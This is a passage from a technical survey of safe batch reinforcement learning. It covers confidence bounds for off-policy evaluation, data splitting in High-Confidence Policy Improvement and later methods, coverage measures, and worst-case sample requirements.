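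Hoeffding's margin grows slowly as δ is divided among more candidates, because δ enters it through a logarithm. With 20 candidates and a total δ of 0.05, the logarithm doubles from ln(1/0.05) ≈ 3 to ln(20/0.05) ≈ 6, and the margin grows by a factor of 1.41. A margin of 0.05 then takes 1,200 trajectories instead of 600, if the candidates produced the data themselves. The margin grows by a factor of 1.8 with 1,000 candidates and 2.4 with a million.

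The method is harder to apply when a program adjusts a policy's parameters continuously, because there are infinitely many candidates. An analyst could cover 10 parameters with a grid of 100 values each, and the 10²⁰ policies would widen the margin only about fourfold. But the bound holds for policies between the grid points only if a small change in a parameter changes the weighted returns only slightly, which is hard to ensure when each weight is a product of 20 ratios. Kuzborskij and colleagues note that bounds covering a whole class of policies have to hold for the worst policy in it and tend to be conservative.

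The union bound also subtracts as much when candidates are nearly the same as when they are unrelated. *Policy Learning with Confidence* (Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by treating the estimates as normally distributed and using the correlations between them. It subtracts k standard errors from every estimate, with k chosen so that the probability of any estimate being more than k standard errors too high is δ. For 20 unrelated policies, k is 2.80, almost the same as the union bound's 2.81. As the policies become more alike, k falls towards the 1.64 used for a single policy.

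### Splitting the batch

The other fix is to use one part of the batch to choose a single candidate and the rest to test it. Because the candidate is fixed before the test, a bound for one policy applies at the full δ, even if the search covered a million policies.

If four-fifths of the trajectories are used for the test, Hoeffding's margin grows by a factor of 1.12, about the same as for a union bound over two candidates. The larger drawback is that only a fifth of the data is left for the search, which may therefore return a poor candidate.

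The test set can be used for only one test. If a candidate fails and the analyst adjusts the search and tests a new candidate on the same trajectories, the analyst has tested two candidates and chosen the second knowing the first result. An analyst who expects to try again needs to reserve more trajectories.

*SNPL* instead uses the same data for learning and evaluation. It relies on stable selection rules, whose choice of policy depends only weakly on any one record. This limits how much the choice can overfit to chance patterns in the batch, and the analyst can correct the bound for the overfitting that remains.

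### High-Confidence Policy Improvement

In 2015, Thomas and colleagues built data splitting into a complete algorithm, High-Confidence Policy Improvement. It puts one-fifth of the trajectories into a search set and four-fifths into a test set. Any learning method could supply the candidate policy, but theirs accounts for the test the candidate will have to pass.

For each policy π that the search considers, the algorithm uses the search set to compute two numbers. V̂(π) is the self-normalised estimate of the policy's value. L̂(π) is a prediction of the lower bound that the test set will give. It combines the mean and variance of the weighted returns in the search set with m, the number of trajectories in the test set. With the t-test, for example, L̂(π) = X̄ − t·S/√m. The search then maximises

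f(π) = V̂(π) if L̂(π) ≥ V_min, and f(π) = L̂(π) otherwise.

The search picks as its candidate the policy with the best estimated value among those that look likely to pass the test. If none does, it picks the one with the highest predicted bound. The self-normalised estimate is biased, but this cannot affect safety because the test does not use it. The algorithm then computes the candidate's actual lower bound on the test set and returns the candidate if the bound reaches V_min. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

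With few trajectories, the search tends to overfit. It finds a policy that seems excellent and certain to pass on the search set, and that policy then fails the test. Thomas and colleagues counter this by searching only among mixtures of a new policy π and the initial policy π₀:

μ(a|s) = α·π(a|s) + (1 − α)·π₀(a|s).

If the initial policy takes an action with probability 0.4 and α is 0.5, the mixture can take it with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. A small α keeps the search close to the initial policy, which limits both overfitting and the possible improvement.

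When the initial policy produced the data, mixing also reduces the importance weights, especially over long trajectories. In mountain car, a ratio of 2.9 at each of 20 steps gave a weight of over a billion. Mixing with α = 0.5 lowers the ratio to 1.95 and the largest weight to about 630,000, while α = 0.1 lowers them to 1.19 and 32.

The algorithm chooses α by cross-validation. It divides the search set into up to 20 parts, searches on all but one of them, and scores the result on the part left out. After doing this for every part, it keeps the α with the best average score and searches again on the whole search set.

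Thomas and colleagues tested the method on mountain car at δ = 0.05, with 100 trials at each batch size and without mixing. With the exact truncated bound, the algorithm never changed the policy when it had 50 trajectories, but it could improve it with 900. They report that mixing with cross-validation reduced the number needed to 400. The t-test needed fewer trajectories than the exact bound, and the bootstrap needed the fewest. With 5,000 trajectories, all three versions reached an optimal policy.

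These numbers are far smaller than the 100,000 trajectories that gave a bound of 0.154 in the earlier mountain-car test. Much of the difference is probably because the search could pick whichever improvement was easiest to verify, whereas the researchers in the earlier test had to evaluate one given candidate that differed greatly from the behaviour policy.

Thomas and colleagues measured error rates on an incremental version, which deploys each policy that passes, collects more data and searches again. In mountain car, it wrongly accepted a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases, whichever bound it used; the allowed rate was 5%. It made no errors in a gridworld and an advertising simulation. This version reused old test trajectories in later rounds, which breaks the rule that a test set should be used only once. They expected the exact bound to be conservative enough to outweigh the error from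 this reuse.

The low error rates are reassuring, but these problems were not the hardest test of safety, because the initial policies left plenty of room for improvement and a search would often find a better candidate. Errors are most likely when almost every candidate is slightly worse than the baseline, as in the simulation by Cho and colleagues. Versions of High-Confidence Policy Improvement also kept their error rates below the permitted level in that simulation.

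### The highest bound or the best estimate

High-Confidence Policy Improvement chooses the policy with the highest estimate among those predicted to pass. Chernozhukov and colleagues instead choose the policy with the highest lower bound. These rules can lead to different choices. Suppose the required level is 0.60, policy A has an estimate of 0.70 with a standard error of 0.04, and policy B has an estimate of 0.66 with a standard error of 0.01. With k = 1.95, which suits two unrelated candidates, the lower bounds are 0.62 for A and 0.64 for B. Both pass, but the first rule chooses A and the second chooses B.

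Either choice meets the safety criterion, since both bounds hold simultaneously with probability 0.95. Choosing B lets the company promise a higher level, but A is probably the better policy if the company has no other reason to expect the two to differ.

Choosing the policy with the highest lower bound is most useful when some candidates have very imprecise estimates. Let π* be the best policy available, V(π) a policy's true value, and s(π) the standard error of its estimate. Suppose that every estimate is within k standard errors of the truth, and that each lower bound is the estimate minus k standard errors. The chosen policy's value is at least its lower bound, which is no lower than the bound for π*. Since the bound for π* is at least V(π*) − 2k·s(π*), the rule loses at most 2k·s(π*) relative to π*, however imprecise the other estimates are. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate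 can lose up to k·s(π*) plus k times the standard error of the chosen policy, which may be very large. Chernozhukov and colleagues prove results of this kind for both rules. The advantage of the highest-bound rule disappears if the estimate for π* is imprecise, because the rule will then tend to choose another policy.

Kuzborskij and colleagues compared the two ways of ranking policies on simulated decisions with five possible actions. One of the three candidate policies was nearly perfect, and the other two were trained to maximise an estimated value. The table gives the chosen policy's average reward over 10 trials. The best candidate earns 1.

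| Ranking by | 5,000 records | 10,000 records | 20,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised lower bound | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Lower bound with damped weights | 0.710 | 0.837 | 0.900 |
| Doubly robust lower bound | no usable bound | 0.837 | 0.941 |
| Doubly robust estimate | 0.896 | 0.871 | 0.951 |

The tightest bound chose the best policy every time. The looser bounds did no better than the plain estimate, although results varied so much between trials that the differences among the last three rows mean little. The contrast was clearer on eight real data sets, where policies chosen by the self-normalised bound averaged 0.90 or 0.91 on every set and those chosen by the doubly robust estimate averaged between 0.21 and 0.91. On two of the eight, no method gave a usable bound at δ = 0.01, so Kuzborskij and colleagues raised δ to 0.05.

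They conclude that selection should use confidence bounds. Their results favour this over ranking by estimates alone, particularly when some candidates come from a search that maximised an estimate. They did not test the compromise in High-Confidence Policy Improvement, where a policy with an inflated estimate still has to pass a separate test.

### Testing the difference from the baseline

If the required level is an estimate of the baseline's value and that estimate is too low, a candidate can pass the test and still be worse than the policy it replaces. Cho and colleagues criticise High-Confidence Policy Improvement for ignoring the uncertainty in this estimate.

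*Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) presents a method for search engines and similar systems that replaces the deployed policy only when the candidate's lower bound reaches the deployed policy's upper bound. Because either bound can fail, the guarantee holds with probability 1 − 2δ.

This wastes data if the two policies often act alike. When the baseline produced the batch, each trajectory gives a direct estimate of the difference between the two values:

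V(π) − V(π_b) is the average of R·(w − 1).

If both policies assign a trajectory the same probability, then w = 1 and the trajectory contributes 0 whatever its return, because its randomness affects both policies equally and cancels out.

For example, suppose a website's baseline and candidate behave identically for nine visitors in ten, 60% of whom click. For the remaining tenth, the baseline shows advertisement A or B with equal probability, and the candidate always shows A. Of these visitors, 70% click on A and 50% on B. The baseline is then worth 0.60 and the candidate 0.61. Using normal approximations at δ = 0.05, the number of records needed to shrink the margin to this gain of 0.01 is:

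| Test | Records |
|---|---|
| Lower bound for the candidate against an upper bound for the baseline, each at δ/2 | 42,000 |
| Lower bound for the candidate against the baseline's exact value | 8,300 |
| Lower bound for the difference | 1,600 |

Testing the difference takes fewer records than comparing against a baseline, even one whose value is known exactly, because it removes the variation among visitors whom both policies treat alike. Since R·(w − 1) is never below −1, the analyst can still use the exact bounds for nonnegative returns by adding 1 to every term and subtracting 1 from the resulting bound.

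### Testing several cut-offs at once

Cho and colleagues apply this test to threshold policies, which treat everyone whose score reaches a cut-off. For example, a hospital might refer every patient whose risk score reaches a certain level. If the baseline and the candidate use different cut-offs, they differ only in how they treat people whose scores lie between the two, so only those people contribute to the estimated difference. The method adds a doubly robust correction to reduce the variance further.

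Like High-Confidence Policy Improvement, it uses 20% of the data for the search and 80% for the test. The simpler version, CSPI, tests only the cut-off with the highest product of estimated gain over the baseline and estimated probability of passing the test. Thomas and colleagues' objective classes a policy as either likely to pass or not, so it doesn't distinguish a candidate that will barely pass from one that will pass easily.

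However, a choice based on a fifth of the data is unstable, and the single candidate may be a poor one by chance. CSPI-MT (MT stands for multiple testing) therefore tests several cut-offs. It starts with the one most likely to pass. It then considers cut-offs with larger estimated gains, starting with those whose estimates are most closely correlated with the first, and adds each one if every cut-off in the group is still predicted to pass. The test uses bounds that hold for the whole group at once, with a multiplier that accounts for the correlations. Neighbouring cut-offs treat most people identically, so testing several widens the bounds only slightly. Among the cut-offs that pass, the algorithm returns the one with the largest estimated gain on the entire data set. Reusing the search data here does not invalidate the guarantee, because the bounds cover every policy the algorithm can return.

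Cho and colleagues tried both versions on simulated data and on resampled records from a French experiment that compared public with private job counselling for 33,797 unemployed people. In the French data, the score was age and the outcome was employment within six months. At an error probability of 0.05, both versions passed the safety test more than twice as often as High-Confidence Policy Improvement with a t-test in two simulations, and about 50% more often on the French data. The exact version of High-Confidence Policy Improvement never found an improvement, although at least half of the cut-offs were better than the baseline.

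The comparison is less one-sided than it appears. For the exact version, Cho and colleagues replaced the original algorithm's truncated bound with Hoeffding's inequality, using a range as large as 66 in the simulations. They also modified both older versions to test differences, so testing differences cannot explain the improvement over the t-test. Much of the gain probably comes from the doubly robust correction. The simulations were the ideal case for it, because outcomes depended linearly on recorded features and the regression was also linear. The advantage was indeed smaller on the French data. Testing several cut-offs helped most in a simulation where the treatment affected only people with extreme scores.

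CSPI and CSPI-MT also rely on a normal approximation, so their guarantee becomes exact only as the batch grows without limit. The simulation with no good candidates is the most relevant check, and in it both kept their error rates below the permitted level.

### Finding candidates that can pass

Splitting the data allows an unbiased test of the chosen policy, but it doesn't improve the choice. Bastani and colleagues therefore argue that the search should take the later test into account from the start. Their test divides the estimated gain over the baseline by its standard error to get a z-score, and accepts the policy if the score is high enough. At δ = 0.05 the threshold is 1.64. A policy with an expected z-score of 1.64 passes half the time, and one with an expected z-score of 3.3 passes about 95% of the time.

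Mixing a policy with the baseline does not change its z-score, at least for single decisions. A mixture with parameter α changes w − 1 to α(w − 1), so the gain and its standard error shrink by the same factor. A policy can raise the z-score only by moving further from the baseline for some people than for others.

Bastani and colleagues worked out which policy has the highest expected z-score. It departs from the baseline for everyone who could benefit, and departs furthest where the treatments' average effects differ most and outcomes vary least. It assigns probabilities instead of fixed treatments. For people whose outcomes are very noisy, it stays close to the baseline, which keeps their noise out of the comparison. The improvement is small but likely to pass the test. Increasing the expected gain beyond this policy's lowers the expected z-score, so the user has to choose a point on that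 trade-off.

The policy with the highest expected outcome can have a much lower z-score. Under conditions the paper calls somewhat pathological, its z-score can approach zero as the number of people grows. The analysis gives a formula for the highest z-score that any policy could be expected to reach. An analyst can use this formula before looking at any test outcomes to judge whether the test has a realistic chance of confirming any improvement. The theory assumes that the mean and variance of each person's outcomes are known, but in practice a model has to estimate them from the search data. An inaccurate model will make the candidate policy worse, but the separate test still limits the chance of accepting a harmful one.

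*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also changes the baseline only for some people, but without modelling each person's outcomes. Its method can abstain from choosing between two treatments, and the people for whom it abstains get the treatment the baseline assigns.

The learner uses half of the search data to find the policy with the highest estimated value, then collects all the policies that do nearly as well on that half. If two near-best policies disagree about a patient, the data do not clearly show which treatment that patient should get. For each near-best policy, the learner creates a version that abstains wherever that policy disagrees with the best one. It uses the other half to choose among these versions, counting each abstention as the average result of the two treatments plus a small bonus p. A larger bonus leads to more abstention, which brings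 the policy closer to the baseline.

The right bonus depends on the data, so the algorithm tries 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. It replaces the abstentions with the baseline's decisions and tests the resulting policies in that order, starting with the one that tends to change the most decisions. It returns the first policy whose estimated gain has a lower bound above zero. The algorithm combines data splitting with a union bound, so each of the five tests uses an error probability of δ/5. When δ is 0.05, this is 0.01, and the algorithm subtracts 2.33 standard errors instead of 1.64.

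The bonus is only a rough substitute for the baseline's performance. During the search, abstaining counts as slightly better than a coin toss between the treatments, but the baseline may do much better or worse than that on the patients for whom the policy abstains. This mismatch can make the learner miss a good candidate, but it does not weaken the guarantee, because the safety test uses the baseline's actual decisions.

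In simulations with 200 to 5,000 records, Sawarni and colleagues compared their abstention algorithm with two versions of High-Confidence Policy Improvement and with a simple alternative that tests the policy with the highest estimated value. They varied the noise and the gap between the baseline and the best policy, repeating each setting at least 100 times. The simple alternative did best with 500 records or fewer. With 1,000 or more, their algorithm found improvements most often and produced the largest average gains. It probably did poorly on small batches because it divides its search data in half again and then applies a stricter test.

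The error rate stayed at or below 5%, but the test assumes the average difference is normally distributed, and the simulations suited that assumption. Each patient had a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 of receiving either treatment, and the algorithm was given these probabilities, so no weight exceeded 10. The results therefore provide little evidence about batches in which the behaviour policy almost never took the action that the candidate is most likely to take.

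## What the batch must cover

A hospital that follows its protocol closely may have given an alternative treatment to only one patient in 100, or to none. How useful its records are then depends less on their number than on which decisions they contain.

### Size, quality and coverage

Size is the number of trajectories, n. Quality is how good the recorded behaviour was, as measured by the behaviour policy's value. Coverage is how well the batch represents the states a given policy would reach and the actions it would take.

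Suppose a hospital has a batch of a million records of patients who took its standard drug, and most of them recovered. The batch contains no information about a second drug. A trial that gave 500 patients one drug or the other by coin toss is 2,000 times smaller, and its patients may have fared worse, but it covers both drugs.

Coverage depends on the candidate policy. The million records cover policies that stay close to current practice, but not one that moves everybody to the second drug. More records help only if doctors sometimes make the missing decision. If they gave the second drug to one patient in 10,000, a million records would contain about 100 examples, but if they never gave it, another million records of the same kind would contain none. A batch is concentrated, whatever its size, if a few states and actions make up nearly all the data. Skilled, consistent doctors tend to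 produce concentrated batches because they seldom choose a treatment they think is inferior.

### Measuring coverage

The minimum requirement is support, which means the behaviour policy sometimes takes each action the candidate might take in each state the candidate might reach.

Support does not distinguish an action taken half the time from one taken once in a million decisions, but a density ratio does. Let d(s, a) be the share of its steps that the candidate spends in state s taking action a, and let μ(s, a) be the share of the data with that combination. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, use the largest value of this ratio:

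C = max d(s, a) / μ(s, a).

If the candidate spends 30% of its steps on a combination that makes up 0.5% of the data, C is at least 60. If the data can never contain that combination, C is infinite. C is usually called the concentrability coefficient.

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a stricter version, which takes the largest ratio over all policies and all time steps. If a problem has 100 combinations of state and action, and each is reached with certainty by some policy, the all-policy coefficient is at least 100. This is because the combinations' shares of the data add up to 1, so at least one share is 1/100 or less. Testing one fixed candidate requires only that candidate's ratio to be moderate. A search that might return any policy needs either the stricter condition or a method that avoids poorly covered policies. In problems with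 few states, such methods need only the best policy's ratio to be finite, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*.

Both ratios describe the distribution that produced the batch. The simplest measure of the batch itself is N(s, a), the number of times each action appears in each state. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, give a count that is enough to learn a policy within ζ of the best one with probability 1 − δ:

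N(s, a) ≥ 8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) · ln( 2·S·A·2^S / δ ) for every s and a.

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and V is the largest possible size of a return. For a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves, with γ = 0.95, V = 1, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 8 million records of each of the 100 state-action pairs. This requirement is sufficient but not necessary, and Laroche and his co-authors note that the guarantee behind it would have been trivial in all their experiments.

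The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², summarises coverage in one number. Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, explain what this number estimates, which is n divided by the average squared weight under the behaviour policy. Write n_eff for that true quantity. With returns between 0 and 1, the variance of the importance-weighted average is at most 1/n_eff, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

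V(π) ≥ X̄ − √( (1 − δ) / (δ · n_eff) ).

This bound requires the weights to have a finite variance, but they don't need an upper limit. However, its dependence on δ is no longer logarithmic, so a smaller δ requires much more data. For a margin of 0.05, the effective sample size must be 7,600 at δ = 0.05 and 39,600 at δ = 0.01. Over whole trajectories, the true n_eff also depends on the environment, so the analyst usually has to estimate it from the batch, and that estimate can be badly wrong.

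### What a batch misses by chance

Suppose the behaviour policy takes an action 1% of the time, in a state that every trajectory visits once. The probability that a batch of 100 trajectories contains no example of the action is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The batch needs 299 trajectories to have a 95% chance of containing at least one example, and one example gives little information about the action's average result.

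Suppose the candidate takes this action half the time and the policies agree everywhere else. A trajectory with the rare action gets a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50, and every other trajectory gets 0.5/0.99, or about 0.505. The true effective sample size of 100 trajectories is about 4. But in the 37% of batches without the rare action, all the weights are equal, so the formula gives 100, the highest possible result, even though these batches contain no data on half of the candidate's decisions.

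The average weight is a better warning here, because it should be near 1 and is only 0.505. It helps less if the candidate takes the rare action only 5% of the time. The average weight in a batch without that action is then 0.96, which seems close enough to 1, although a fatal result from that action would matter a great deal. Counts of the candidate's likely actions in the batch show that the action is missing in both cases.

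Gaps become much more common when decisions are sequential. Suppose a trajectory has ten steps, the behaviour policy chooses between two actions by coin toss at each step, and the candidate always takes a particular one. A recorded trajectory matches all the candidate's choices with probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. A batch of 1,000 trajectories has a 38% chance of containing no match.

*Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Guo, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) uses an example to show how the amount of data needed grows with the horizon, H, the number of decisions in a trajectory. In the example, the correct action moves the agent along a chain of states, and the other action moves it into a second chain with no rewards. The only reward is 1, received after H correct actions in a row. The candidate policy always acts correctly, so its value is 1.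 A trajectory with H correct actions has a weight of 2^H, and all others have a weight of 0.

The variance of the importance-weighted estimate is (2^H − 1)/n. With ten steps and 1,000 trajectories, its standard deviation is about 1.01, slightly more than the value being estimated. The self-normalised estimate is 1 if the batch contains a match and 0 otherwise, so it is wrong by the full range of returns in 38% of batches. The number of trajectories both estimators need grows as 2^H. For a 95% chance of at least one match, the batch needs about 3,100 trajectories for ten steps, 3.1 million for 20 and 3.4 quadrillion for 50.

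The growth is slower when the policies are similar, but it is still exponential. If the behaviour policy takes the candidate's action 90% of the time at each step, 35% of ten-step trajectories match. At 50 steps 0.5% match, and at 100 steps about 1 in 38,000 do.

### Untried actions and the sign of returns

A batch cannot contain an action that the behaviour policy never takes. The missing action's effect on a lower bound depends on how the analyst has scaled the returns.

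Suppose a website has always shown advertisement A, whose average return is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. A candidate policy shows A half the time and a new advertisement, B, the other half. Its value is 0.45 plus half of B's unknown average return, so it lies between 0.45 and 0.95. Every record has a weight of 0.5 because the candidate shows A half as often as the website did, and the weighted returns average 0.45. This average in effect counts B's return as zero, the worst possible, so a lower bound based on it is valid but low.

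Suppose the analyst instead records losses by subtracting 1 from each return, so the scale runs from −1 to 0. The problem is the same, but zero is now the best possible return.

| Scale of returns | Candidate's possible values | Average weighted return | Self-normalised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.45 to 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| −1 to 0 | −0.55 to −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.10 |

The average weighted return has moved from the bottom of the possible range to the top. A candidate that always shows B does even better on the second scale. All its weights are 0, so its average is 0, the highest possible score. The sample variance is also 0, so a t-test subtracts nothing from the average and gives a lower bound of 0. A program searching for the policy with the highest estimate would therefore favour policies that avoid the actions in the data.

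Thomas and colleagues prove that a lower bound remains valid even if the batch leaves some actions untried, but their proof requires that returns are never negative. If no return is positive, leaving trajectories out cannot lower the total, so the inequality in their proof reverses.

The shift mentioned earlier, which here adds 1 to every return before weighting and subtracts 1 from the result, restores the guarantee. The calculation shows why:

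E[w(R + 1)] − 1 = E[wR] − (1 − E[w]).

The last term, 1 − E[w], is the probability that the candidate produces a trajectory the behaviour policy cannot produce. The shift therefore assigns each such trajectory the lowest possible return, −1. In the example, it subtracts 0.5 from −0.05, which gives −0.55, the bottom of the range.

The shift must use the lowest possible return, not the lowest recorded one. If no recorded patient died, setting zero at the worst recorded outcome would treat an untried, lethal dose as no worse than that outcome. Rescaling makes no difference to the self-normalised estimate, because dividing by the total weight in effect assumes, on either scale, that B performs as well as A, and the batch provides no evidence for that.

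The same problem can arise by chance when support holds but the batch is small. In the ten-step example with returns from −1 to 0, 38% of batches contain no match, and in those the candidate's estimate is 0, the highest possible return. Hoeffding's bound remains valid because its margin allows for a loss of 1 with a weight of 1,024, which the t-test and the bootstrap do not. But that margin is about 40, so the bound is useless when returns can't fall below −1.

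### Weighting states instead of trajectories

Guo and colleagues' chain is hard for any method, because only one trajectory in 2^H reaches the reward. In many other problems, the relevant states and actions appear often even though few trajectories match the candidate policy at every step. Suppose a coin toss picks each of ten actions, and each action earns a reward that does not depend on earlier decisions. Among 1,000 trajectories, about 500 contain the candidate's action at any given step, even if none matches it at all ten. An analyst can estimate the candidate's average reward at each step separately and add up the results.

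Marginalised importance sampling generalises this idea. It replaces the product of action ratios with a single ratio for each step,

w_t(s, a) = (probability that the candidate is in state s and takes action a at step t) / (the same probability under the behaviour policy),

and estimates the candidate's value as the sum over steps of the average of w_t·r_t. In the example this ratio is 2 at every step, whereas the trajectory weight reaches 1,024.

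This requires the recorded state to contain everything from the past that affects the future. The ratios also depend on how the environment moves between states, so the analyst has to estimate them. Feng, Ren and colleagues (2020) point out in *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* that this estimation introduces bias. The exact bounds described earlier could use the ordinary trajectory weight because it involves no such estimate.

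The analyst can also build a model by counting how often each action in each state led to each next state, then compute the candidate's value in that model. Laroche and colleagues contrast this approach with importance sampling. For a fixed range of returns, the error in their bound grows in proportion to the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), so the amount of data needed grows with the square of the horizon rather than exponentially. The result requires a finite number of fully recorded states and enough data on the actions the policy changes.

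Guo and colleagues instead shorten the horizon by using policies that choose among options, which are routines lasting several steps, such as driving to a given location. If the candidate and the behaviour policy use the same routines and differ only in when they choose them, the weight has only one ratio per routine. With routines of at least J steps, the worst-case variance grows as 2^(H/J) instead of 2^H. For 20 steps and five-step routines, this factor is 16 instead of about a million.

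They also propose dropping the ratios for early decisions when estimating a later reward. The resulting bias equals the covariance between the dropped part of the weight and the rest of the weighted reward, and it is zero if the early decisions do not affect that reward. Their algorithm estimates this bias and the variance from the batch, then uses both to choose how many recent ratios to keep. On a simulated problem made of 50 loosely connected episodes, its mean squared error was at most about a tenth of the other estimators'. However, the simulation suited the method, and a biased estimate cannot support an exact lower bound unless the analyst can bound the bias.

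*Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) gives an example in which the state is hidden. An agent moves along one of two corridors that look identical. At each step it can continue, or take a gate that puts it in the upper or the lower corridor. The final reward is 1 with probability 1/4 in one corridor and 3/4 in the other. The only unknown is which corridor the agent enters if it continues at the first step. The candidate policy always continues, so its value is either 1/4 or 3/4.

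Coverage is excellent by the usual measures, since the behaviour policy takes every action with probability at least 1/6 and the agent is in each corridor at least a third of the time after the first step. But a gate erases the effect of the first step, so only trajectories without gates are informative. Their share is (1/3)·(2/3)^(H−2), where H is the number of steps. Even the best possible method needs 43 trajectories to tell the two cases apart with 90% reliability when H is 4, and 143,982 when H is 24. If the records showed which corridor the agent was in after the first step, four trajectories would be enough.

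In a long corridor, a marginalised estimator that mistook the identical-looking positions for states would put the candidate's value near 1/2, which is wrong in both cases, and more data would only make the estimate look more precise. Jajoo built the example as a worst case and does not claim that it resembles ordinary navigation. Jajoo developed the arguments in this recent preprint with help from ChatGPT, but the proof assistant Lean has verified the proofs of its main results.

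### When there are too many states to count

The advertising site describes each visitor with 31 numbers, so exactly the same state may never occur twice. State-action counts are then useless, and the learner has to generalise from similar states. The standard approach is function approximation, which uses a formula for the Q-function. Q(s, a) is the expected remaining return after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. A common formula is a weighted sum of d known features of the state and action.

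Several papers describe problems that require an enormous batch even though this formula is correct and the data meet the paper's assumptions. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, assume that the data cover all the features evenly. Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, lets an adviser who knows the type of problem choose the data in advance. Foster and colleagues require the data to cover every state that any policy can reach, while Liu and colleagues require this only for the best policy. In the table, S is the number of states.

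| Result | What the learner can rely on | Data it may still need |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Every policy's Q-function is linear in d known features, and the data cover all features evenly | About (d/2)^H records to evaluate a policy |
| Zanette | The relevant Q-function is linear in d features, and the learner sees exact rewards and transitions at the best points chosen in advance | About (1/(1 − γ))^d points |
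| Foster and colleagues | Every policy's Q-function is one of two known functions, and the all-policy coefficient is at most 16 | A multiple of S^(1/3) records |
| Liu and colleagues | The best policy's Q-function is one of four known functions, and its density ratio is at most 2 | A multiple of √S or 1/Δ² records, whichever is smaller |

Wang and colleagues' example has a special state at each step that never appears in the data. Its features are a combination of those of d/2 ordinary states, and its value is √(d/2) times as large as theirs. The learner can compute the special state's value from the ordinary ones, but doing so multiplies any error by √(d/2) at every step. With d = 20 features and ten steps, the candidate's value is 0 if the average final reward in the ordinary states is 0, and 1 if that average is 0.00001. Detecting that difference takes on the order of 10 billion records.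 The density ratio is infinite because the special states are missing from the data, and covering the features evenly does not make up for their absence.

Zanette's result is for data without noise. Each record relates the value of one state and action to the discounted value of the next, so the learner observes φ − γφ′, the features of the first minus the discounted features of the second. If φ′ equals φ/γ, this difference is zero and the record provides no information. In Zanette's examples, the crucial information lies in a tiny region of the feature space that a fixed batch will almost certainly miss. A learner that could choose each experiment after seeing the result of the last would find it easily. The difficulty is specific to problems with no fixed end. If trajectories have H steps, d·H well-chosen noise-free records are enough.

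Foster and colleagues rule out missing states as the explanation. Their data cover every reachable state but also include states that no policy can reach, which create misleading correlations. The amount of data required grows with the cube root of the number of states. That is only 1,000 for a billion states, so the result matters mainly when states are practically unlimited, as they are on the advertising site. Foster and colleagues also prove a version for data collected by running policies, where the requirement grows either with the number of states or exponentially with the coefficient or the horizon.

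Liu and colleagues also strengthened the assumptions by using four functions that satisfy Bellman completeness, meaning that computing values one step back from any function in the set gives another in the set. Earlier work had shown that this condition is enough when the data cover all policies. In their example, the first decision leads to one of two large groups of states, and only one group leads to the best outcome. If the batch consists of separate steps, one record shows which state an action led to. The learner needs a second record, starting from that state, to find out which group the state belongs to, and it will have few such pairs until the batch reaches about √S records. The learner can also identify the better group from a small difference Δ between the first rewards, but this takes about 1/Δ² records. It can therefore narrow the Q-function down to a few possibilities without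 knowing which policy is safe to deploy.

Records of whole trajectories would solve this example, because they show where each state leads. Liu and colleagues construct a longer example in which they are not enough to learn the best policy. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) shows that whole trajectories are enough for the easier task of evaluating a given policy, if every policy's Q-function is linear and the all-policy coefficient is finite. A company that stores its data as separate steps may therefore lose information it needs later.

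These are all worst cases, and a typical problem may be easier, but they show that a guarantee needs more than a correct formula and broad coverage. Wang and colleagues identify two conditions that are enough for evaluating a policy with linear features. One is a version of completeness. The other is that the data stay close to what the candidate policy would encounter, so that the mismatch factors for each step have a small product when multiplied over all steps. Over 20 steps, a factor of 1.1 per step gives about 7, while a factor of 2 gives about a million.

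Feng and colleagues compute confidence bounds by assuming that the Q-function belongs to a chosen class, without using importance weights or knowing the behaviour policy. Their method considers every function in the class that is nearly consistent with the recorded rewards and transitions, and the lower bound is the smallest value that any of these functions gives the candidate policy. When the batch has poor coverage, more functions are consistent with the data, so the bound falls. If the true Q-function is outside the class, the bound can be too high.

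For linear Q-functions, *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) derives a coverage number Ĉ that the analyst can compute from the batch. The error of a standard least-squares estimate is at most proportional to √( Ĉ·(d + ln(1/δ)) / n ), so n/Ĉ acts as an effective sample size without trajectory weights. This error bound depends on the assumption of linearity, which the analyst cannot check for states and actions missing from the batch.

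## How rare data lead a learner to a catastrophic policy

When a batch contains few records of an action, the action's estimated value can be much higher or lower than its true value. A learner that maximises estimated value favours overestimated actions, so it tends to choose those with the fewest records.

### The pull of rarely tried actions

Suppose a hospital has given thousands of patients its standard treatment, which works for 60% of them, and has tried 50 alternatives once each. Each alternative works for only 5% of patients. The probability that all 50 trials failed is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so there is a 92% chance that at least one alternative has a recorded success rate of 100%. A learner that picks the treatment with the highest recorded rate will then switch every patient to such an alternative. Averaged over all possible batches, the policy it returns works for about 9% of patients.

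More trials of the alternatives would help. With 20 trials each, the most successful of the 50 would usually have three or four successes, and the learner would keep the standard treatment. More records of the standard treatment would not help, because its estimate is already accurate. *A Tutorial* (2025) makes the general point that even when the batch covers the best policy, a learner can abandon it for poorly supported actions.

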